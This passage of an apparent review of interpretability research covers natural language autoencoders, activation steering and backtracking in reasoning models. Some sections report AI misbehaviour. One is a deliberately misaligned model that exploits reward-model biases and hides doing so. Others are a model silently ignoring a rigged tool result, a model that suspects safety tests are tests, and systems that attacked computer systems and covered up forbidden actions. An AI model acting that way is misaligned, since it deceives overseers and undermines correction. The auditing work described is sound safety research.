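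$$\text{IPG}_i = \sum_t h_{t,i} \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \text{mean}\left[\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, \tfrac{k}{10} h_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\, A\right]$$

Here $h_{t,i}$ is component $i$ at token $t$ (either one number in the residual stream or one latent), $a_t$ is the token written, and $s_t$ is the text before it. The mean is over the sampled responses. The ten steps scale the activations up from near zero to their real values, which makes the estimate less noisy than a single gradient. A component scores highly if raising it makes the tokens of good responses more likely and those of bad ones less likely.

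Ten steps on five responses of 3,750 tokens each require forward and backward passes over fewer than 200,000 tokens, compared with 28 million for resampling. Li and colleagues needed two hours on one GPU for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the method identifies components rather than sentences. It sums the scores over the whole trace, and when the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive plan or filler.

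The method's accuracy is also uncertain. Li and colleagues compared its top-ranked neurons with those in the randomly chosen groups whose removal most reduced the model's accuracy. The overlap was 31% for the Qwen model and 25% for a 1.5B distillation of R1 with much longer traces. Chance would give 6%, and other gradient-based methods did little better than that. The method clearly finds some neurons that matter, but most of its top-ranked neurons were not among those identified by the removal test.

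Removing its top latents reduced the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random latents reduced it only to 59.8%. Removing the top latents also hardly affected performance on a test of ordinary instructions. The results from amplifying neurons are less convincing. On the 2024 AIME, the method raised the score from 10.0% to 20.0%, but amplifying random neurons raised it to 16.7%, and amplifying the most active neurons also raised it to 20.0%. On GPQA Diamond, the method scored 33.3%, against 26.8% for random neurons, when a reward model graded the responses. In a separate comparison that used the correctness of the answer as the reward, it scored 26.8%, the same as random neurons.

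Li and colleagues also amplified the neurons they found in the Qwen model in the 1.5B distillation of R1. Its score rose from 60.6% to 63.8% on MATH-500 and from 16.7% to 30.0% on the 2024 AIME. If this result holds, a team could find components in a model with short responses and reuse them in a related reasoning model. The result still needs a comparison with random neurons, since those raised the Qwen model's AIME score.

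### Sentences and the computation behind them

A sceptic could object that thought anchors reveal little about what happens inside the model. Two models that wrote the same sentences with the same probabilities would get the same resampling scores, even if their internal computations differed. Resampling shows that sentence 13 changed the answer to the bits problem, but not what led the model to write that sentence.

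This is correct, but the text is also part of the computation. The text so far determines everything a standard language model carries from one token to the next, so Goodfire could collect activations from finished traces. If changing a sentence changes the answer, that sentence is a cause of the answer.

A sentence with a high resampling score may affect the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. While writing "Let me think", a model could compute something useful that it later retrieves through attention, and the sentence would score highly as a result. Researchers could test this by replacing an important sentence with a paraphrase. If the effect survives, the meaning probably matters. A low score is also ambiguous, because when either of two sentences is enough to lead to the answer, changing only one has no effect. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully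 deal with such cases.

Resampling would be most useful for choosing which tokens to study with an attribution graph. Sentence 13 begins with "Alternatively", one of the ten cue words that Galichin and colleagues used to find reasoning latents. A graph for that word might show whether the model had detected a problem with its first answer or was changing course without detecting one. Finding the sentence requires generating about 28 million tokens. Scaling up the estimate for Gemma 2 9B gives a cost of about $24,000 for a cross-layer transcoder for the 14B model. The graph would still depend on how well researchers can explain attention across hundreds of earlier tokens.

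## Natural language autoencoders on Claude, and the labs' change of priorities

Researchers who use dictionaries and attribution graphs still have to work out what each latent stands for. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that skips this step by turning an activation directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the method works and how Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. By the time the paper came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already stopped making it their main goal to decompose whole models into understandable parts, and Anthropic's team was moving the same way.

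### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both fine-tuned from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor is trained to reproduce the activation from that description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the information passes through a text of under 500 tokens instead of a few active latents.

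The verbaliser's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. Researchers scale the activation by a fixed factor and insert it where the placeholder's embedding would go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The two models train to minimise

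$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the text that the verbaliser AV writes, and AR is the reconstructor. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

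### Training the two copies

Unmodified copies of the model don't work, because the verbaliser hasn't been trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore starts with supervised examples. The team cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to write this list from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This stage typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

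In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. The versions for open models use the group comparison method that DeepSeek used to train R1. The team based the reward on the logarithm of the error and added a KL penalty. In the same step, the reconstructor is trained on the new descriptions by ordinary regression.

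The reward does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

### Results on three Claude models

The team trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model. The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount. Galichin's dictionary for the distilled R1 model accounted for a similar share of variation, but the results cannot be ranked because they differ in model, layer and scaling.

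The team also tested whether the descriptions became more informative, using five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. Scores on all five improved during training, though some of the gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability there came from the supervised stage. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests. When NLAs have different target models, then, the one with the higher FVE isn't necessarily more informative.

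### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In five such conversations, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model wrote any of it, and rarely to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the references began before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced vodka with champagne in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples.

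In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. An attribution graph supported this: latents for "ends with 91" were active on the original question, and the model attended more to its earlier answer than to the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

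The team also tested some descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, it ends with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time.

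A second edit is better evidence because it didn't contain the expected output. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the result produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

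### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him, and in the transcript the team presents, its written reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be a test. But one of the autoencoder's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

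To measure this more widely, the team took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing test awareness if a language model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding. In ordinary conversations from users who had allowed training on their data, the rate was below 1%.

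The rates depend heavily on the number of descriptions sampled, which was 50. If descriptions were independent, only 0.6% of them would need to mention a test to produce a rate of 26%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice of 50 arbitrary and recommend using the rates only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model's written reasoning showed, because the randomly sampled tokens often missed the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion.

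As expected, the rate rose on all six evaluations when the team steered Opus 4.6 towards a direction for being tested, and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

The verbaliser, itself a copy of Claude, may still infer a test from an activation that contains only the details of the story. More realistic prompts would also make that inference less likely. Steering provides better evidence, because if removing the direction lowers the rate, the unsteered activations probably contained some of that direction.

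### An auditing game with a hidden motive

The most demanding test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as discouraging visits to doctors. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

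An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover why the model behaved so oddly. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list the odd habits. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

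Those tools included a sparse autoencoder trained at the same layer on the same kind of generic text. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for their common cause. In an earlier version of the game, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the Oxford documents. The NLA was not trained on those documents, but it started from the misaligned model's weights, so some of its output could have come from the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than the activation. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two. The distinction matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what a model has learned.

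Agents that could search only the pretraining data found the Oxford documents almost at once with simple text search, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA helped them.

Two choices may have favoured the NLA. The team added a rule that credited evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier grader undervalued such evidence. They also trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

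At a 13% success rate, most audits still fail. If runs were independent, ten attempts would give a 75% chance of at least one correct report, but the auditor would have to recognise it among up to nine wrong ones.

### The cost of reading an activation

Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $2,300 at Amazon's February 2026 price, excluding the supervised stage. It is about 14 times the earlier estimate for one dictionary of 65,536 latents on a model of this size.

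Memory would be a bigger problem for the largest open models. For a model the size of Kimi K2, a full verbaliser and a reconstructor with two-thirds of the layers would together have about 1.7 trillion parameters. Each parameter takes 12 bytes during training, for its weight and the two numbers Adam stores, so the total would be 21 terabytes, or about 260 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Training small low-rank additions instead would need much less memory, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe training two full models.

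An NLA must also generate about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs only a matrix multiplication. The table uses the earlier estimates to compare how much text is needed to read one layer at every token and to resample every sentence 100 times.

| Length of trace | NLA at every token | Resampling every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 3,750 tokens | 1.9 million tokens | 28 million tokens |
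| 32,768 tokens | 16 million tokens | 2.1 billion tokens |

The NLA generates far less text than resampling because its output grows linearly with the length of the trace, while resampling's grows quadratically. The two methods provide different information, though, and a description of an activation doesn't show whether that activation affected the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply the NLA to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and infeasible to monitor a whole training run this way.

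Anthropic typically trained its NLAs from early versions of Claude models. They also appeared to work on the pretrained model and on later variants, although the team did not study this carefully. Anthropic has released its training code, along with trained NLAs for several popular open models and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time.

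### Fluent and partly invented

An NLA's description can be fluent but partly false. One description for the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To study such errors, the team ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Haiku 4.5 extract and check each claim about the text.

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the NLA described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed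 roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

The team also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. If the wording or the order of points carried hidden information, rewriting the text should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing, shuffling the points and translating into French caused only small drops in FVE. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to two or three sentences caused larger drops, but these changes also remove ordinary information. The writing became steadily worse during training, and the reward did not discourage this.

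These checks cover claims about the text the model was reading. Auditors mostly want to know what the model was thinking, and there is no record of that to check a description against. The supervised stage adds to the doubt because its prompt asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'", so the verbaliser first learned to describe thoughts from another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming findings by other methods, as they did with the attribution graph for the rigged tool.

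### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language a text is in. Karvonen and colleagues named these models in 2025. Their training data pair activations with questions whose answers researchers already know, for example from an instruction in the prompt. An oracle is useful when a researcher knows what to ask, but the question can suggest the answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess. The NLA's output mentioned Russian without such a question, which is better evidence than the oracle's answer.

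The Anthropic team also turned their Opus 4.6 verbaliser into an oracle. It did better than an oracle made directly from Opus 4.6, but rewording a question shifted scores by up to 10%. A method that needs less compute, which first trains the model to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, often did as well. Checkpoints from before reinforcement learning sometimes made better oracles than later ones, so reinforcement learning may improve the model's general ability to read activations less than the NLA's own tests suggest.

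Anthropic's J-space work of July 2026 produced a much faster tool, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. For a 27-billion-parameter model with activations 5,000 numbers wide, even a map that went directly from an activation to scores for 250,000 possible tokens would take only about 2.5 billion operations per activation. Writing a 500-token description takes roughly 10,000 times as many operations.

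Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In their tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they call the result preliminary. A lens can't produce an invented sentence, but it can still return spurious words, and it gives researchers less to read than an NLA does.

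### Google DeepMind's negative result

Google DeepMind changed direction earlier, partly because of an experiment with sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed from the training examples. One might expect a classifier built on the autoencoders' latents to do well, because if one latent represents harmful intent, the classifier can rely on it and ignore incidental features of the training prompts, such as length or topic.

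Linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes on sparse autoencoder latents, and they took very little compute to train. The raw probes may have done better because a sparse autoencoder discards part of every activation, which a probe on its latents can't recover. Because of this result and parallel work, the team deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

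Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Latents first seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team added that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness, although dictionary learning researchers had worked for years to improve it. Kantamneni later co-led Anthropic's NLA paper.

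The result is limited because detecting harmful intent means looking for a concept that researchers can already name and label, while dictionaries are supposed to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues also say that latents may be useful for other tasks. But Anthropic's auditing game did require discovery, and the sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help there either.

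### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Researchers would measure their progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal. They would start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only when those failed. Nanda and colleagues still allow curiosity-driven work, but recommend limiting the time spent on it and checking the result on a proxy task.

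*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model as an example of the pragmatic approach. Researchers wanted to reduce the model's awareness of being tested. Simple steering worked better than complex methods and didn't require a complete understanding of the model. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

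The team did not abandon dictionaries altogether. It released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as its new programme.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing models at different levels of abstraction.

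One reason is that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If more of the reasoning stays inside the model, methods that analyse the text, such as thought anchors, will miss more of it.

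The other pressure was that Anthropic needed to find out why Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator needs to know what a model represented at only a few points in one transcript, and can check promising leads by other means. An NLA therefore suits this work even though it makes errors and uses a lot of compute per token.

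Both reasons could hold even if decomposition had not failed. Lindsey's argument is mainly about urgency, whereas Google DeepMind's team also had evidence that its dictionaries were performing worse than simpler tools. Anthropic's researchers continued to work on dictionaries during 2026. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new kind of sparse autoencoder in *Circuits Updates* and called the method a valuable tool.

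### The case for decomposition

Decomposition is still needed for much that NLAs can't do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA can't show which part of an activation led to a claim, how information combines across layers or what algorithm the model runs. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, it might be unable to describe a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that a mechanistic method could detect. The team used dictionaries and attribution graphs to check the NLA's output, so giving up these methods would leave fewer ways to catch made-up claims.

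Demanding an early benefit could also exclude the most important discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a reasonable argument for funding some basic research, but it applies to any research programme, so it is not a reason to choose sparse autoencoders in particular.

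In late 2026, Goodfire offered a more specific reason for optimism when it suggested that researchers may not need a dictionary to decompose a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image model seemed to respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. Other neurons have meanings that grew out of one another. For example, one first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

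In Goodfire's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of what Cammarata calls neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He expects the work to get easier, because each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions, partly by using them to predict when each neuron would activate.

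The 90% figure uses a generous standard, since a neuron with "one main job" can have several offshoots. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the work important but overstated. He warns that the share of interpretable neurons hasn't risen from 1.7% to 90% on a like-for-like basis. Knowing what each neuron responds to also isn't enough to explain how millions of them produce an answer. But if outside researchers confirm the result, they could study large models without paying to train a dictionary for each one. They would still need many neuron descriptions and enough memory to run the models.

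## Backtracking: does one mechanism hold across models?

Researchers can explain a model with dictionaries, written descriptions or single neurons, but each explanation starts with one model. Backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, is a useful test of how far an explanation extends to other models. Many reasoning models backtrack, and their base models rarely do. But two models can both write "Wait, let me try something else" because of quite different internal mechanisms.

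### A direction from the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. The team then took activations at layer 10 from 13 to 8 tokens before each of these sentences, a stretch that usually covers the start of the previous sentence. The steering direction is a difference of averages:

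$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{before backtracking}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{all positions}})$$

Activations at the word "Wait" would mostly reflect the word itself. Activations from before the word can only contain what leads up to it, and directions taken from them also steered the model better.

The team then ran the base model over the same reasoning traces and repeated the calculation. The base model had not written this text, but its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the reasoning model's. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

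Adding either direction increased backtracking by similar amounts in the reasoning model but had no such effect in the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training attached a new behaviour to an existing representation.

They suspect that the direction represents something more abstract than backtracking, and that the two models use it differently. One candidate is confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked at wrong answers from which a model could recover. Without steering, the model reached the right answer in 42 of 260 continuations (16%). Steering towards confidence made recovery less common, while steering away from confidence made it slightly more common.

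### Counting "wait"

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". They compared adding their direction with five other changes: adding the average activation, adding random noise, amplifying the existing activation, and adding directions for deduction or for setting up a problem. Their direction had the largest effect by a clear margin, but random noise also made "wait" noticeably more common. This would be expected if R1 reacts to disturbed activations, as Goodfire suggested, but Ward and colleagues left the noise effect for later work.

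A direction could raise the count just by promoting the word "wait". To check for this, the team multiplied the directions by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. The base model's layer-10 direction did not promote "wait" or "but", while directions from later layers did and were worse at inducing backtracking.

Counting keywords is a less reliable measure of backtracking under steering. GPT-4o classified 63% of sentences containing a keyword as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the two highest strengths tested. Some of the extra "wait"s therefore probably did not mark a change of approach. In its own reading, the team judged a higher share of keyword sentences, about 83%, to be real backtracking.

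The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. It is present throughout the text, including where the model doesn't backtrack, and is sometimes missing where the model does. It steers the model only when applied at moderate strength or above. Ward and colleagues infer that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, and describe their result as an existence proof from a single reasoning model.

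Galichin's team seemed to find the opposite in the same two models, since almost none of their reasoning latents appeared in the base model's dictionary. But they looked at layer 19 rather than layer 10, and a dictionary can omit a direction that the model has. Averaging activations finds a direction whether or not the dictionary has a latent for it.

A better definition of backtracking would not depend on words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their activations without writing text. It defines backtracking as when the model's leading answer stays the same for at least three steps, then changes to another answer that also lasts at least three steps and becomes the final one. This happened in 32% of cases for one variant of the model. In 72% of those, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the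 question, so the model seems to have moved away from a superficial match. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking. The study attributes this gain to the revisions, but the evidence is only a correlation.

### Steering base models into reasoning

If a base model already has the parts of reasoning, steering it at the right moments should make it reason. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek distilled four of the reasoning models from R1. Four more come from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), an open project that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The last, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

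The team first listed each reasoning model's behaviours by training a very small sparse autoencoder on activations averaged over each sentence. They selected dictionaries with 5 to 15 latents and used a language model to name the behaviour each latent captured.

They then trained one steering direction per behaviour in the base model. They fed the reasoning model's traces to the base model and found the tokens where the two models' predictions differed. At each of these tokens, they used the sparse autoencoder to identify the most active behaviour, then adjusted that behaviour's direction to make the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token. They also trained a small network to set the steering strength.

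The resulting hybrid runs both models. If they predict the same next token, it writes that token. Otherwise, it uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a behaviour, adds the matching direction to the base model, and has the base model write the token. The table gives accuracy on MATH500. It also gives the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closed on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

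| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed, MATH500 | Gap closed, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 32% |
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 83% |
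| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 71% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 88% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 29% |

Across three benchmarks, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the ORZ models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but that figure matches their results only if QwQ is included, and the four distilled models alone average 8.5%. The team concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

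The 32B models give the fairest comparison because all three reasoning models started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The hybrid for the ORZ model closed far more of the gap than the other two hybrids. A circuit analysis cited by Hu and colleagues supports the conclusion with a different method. In that analysis, distillation gave models many new attention heads for reasoning, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer.

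This also fits Ward's result, as steering the Llama pair's base model failed in both studies. A base model can therefore represent something relevant to backtracking even when steering cannot make it backtrack. Hu and colleagues summarise this research as showing that base models have the abilities and reinforcement learning teaches them when to use them. The evidence for that comes from the ORZ models, all built on Qwen2.5, and does not cover distilled models.

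### How much the reasoning model contributes

The reasoning model determines at every step whether to intervene and which behaviour to induce, so the base model in the hybrid isn't reasoning alone. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the reasoning model can't be supplying the answers, because the hybrids for ORZ models steer only about 5% to 12% of tokens, using a handful of directions. That argument is weak, because even this much steering could encode an answer. In a 500-token response, steering 5% of tokens means 25 choices among up to 15 behaviours, which could carry almost 100 bits, and an answer between 0 and 999 takes only 10.

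Their control experiments are better evidence. On ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on MATH500 and GSM8K combined. Choosing behaviours at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the trained directions with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base models. Steering at random positions ruined the result for the small model but still closed 28% of the gap for the large one. The trained directions and the choice among them therefore matter, but choosing among them at random still gives some benefit.

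The distilled Llama model's 94.0% score on MATH500 is hard to reconcile with the evaluation's limit of 2,048 tokens for every model, because its traces on that benchmark averaged 3,900 tokens in Galichin's tests. If the reasoning models were actually allowed more tokens than the hybrids, the evaluation would understate the share of the gap that the hybrids closed, especially for distilled models that produce long traces.

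Low recovery could also mean that training failed to find directions that exist, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. Their lists of behaviours also lean towards mathematics, which makes other subjects hard to test.

### Same function, same location, same algorithm

Two models can share a mechanism in several senses. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five properties that could correspond between models. The table applies them to the backtracking direction in Llama 3.1 8B and its reasoning version.

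| Property | Two mechanisms match if they | Backtracking direction |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | No, it induces backtracking in only one model |
| Positional | sit at the same or a similar depth | Yes, it works best from around layer 10 in both |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | Not tested |
| Relational | connect to other parts in the same way | Probably not, since the effects differ |
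| Configurational | have a similar geometry | Yes, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 |

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and treats other shared properties as additional evidence. The two Llama models match in location but not in function, so by that standard they share a representation but not a backtracking mechanism.

Conversely, a model's function and algorithm can stay the same while the location changes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. Pythia-160M completes the Mary and John sentence with a circuit much like GPT-2's, in which "name-mover" heads carry out the last step by copying the right name. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly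 stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads copied the name instead, and the model kept solving the task through the same steps.

Two models can also perform the same task with different algorithms, as GPT-2 and Mamba do here. A researcher who compared only outputs would miss this difference, and one who compared only head numbers would wrongly conclude that Pythia-160M's algorithm had changed.

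Trott considers the objection that automated tools might make generalisation unnecessary, since researchers could analyse every new model. He replies that they would still need a way to describe what the models have in common. For the largest reasoning models, the objection also depends on each new analysis being affordable.

### New text and new tasks

A circuit found with one set of prompts may not explain the model's behaviour on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made 32 variants of four standard tasks, including seven of the Mary and John task. A circuit found on one variant explained another variant of the same task in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In some pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant, which suggests that a model can solve what people regard as one task in more than one way.

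Cosine similarity alone, including the 0.74 in Ward's study, is weak evidence that two steering directions do the same thing. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests steering vectors meant to make models acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. In Gemma 3 12B, directions fitted on any of the datasets worked on GPQA, and one of them worked on other datasets without being aligned with the directions fitted there. In Qwen3.5 9B, directions from different datasets were moderately aligned but had almost no effect.

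*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) fitted steering directions on mathematics and tested them on logic and programming. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, steering raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points in four small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. In Qwen3-4B, for example, it rose from 30.5% to 33.5%. Each model had its own direction, so this tests transfer to new tasks, not to new models.

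### Another training run

Retraining a model with a different random seed changes its starting weights and little else, so it is the easiest test of whether a mechanism recurs. Trott looked at nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He measured how much attention each head pays to the token immediately before the current one:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

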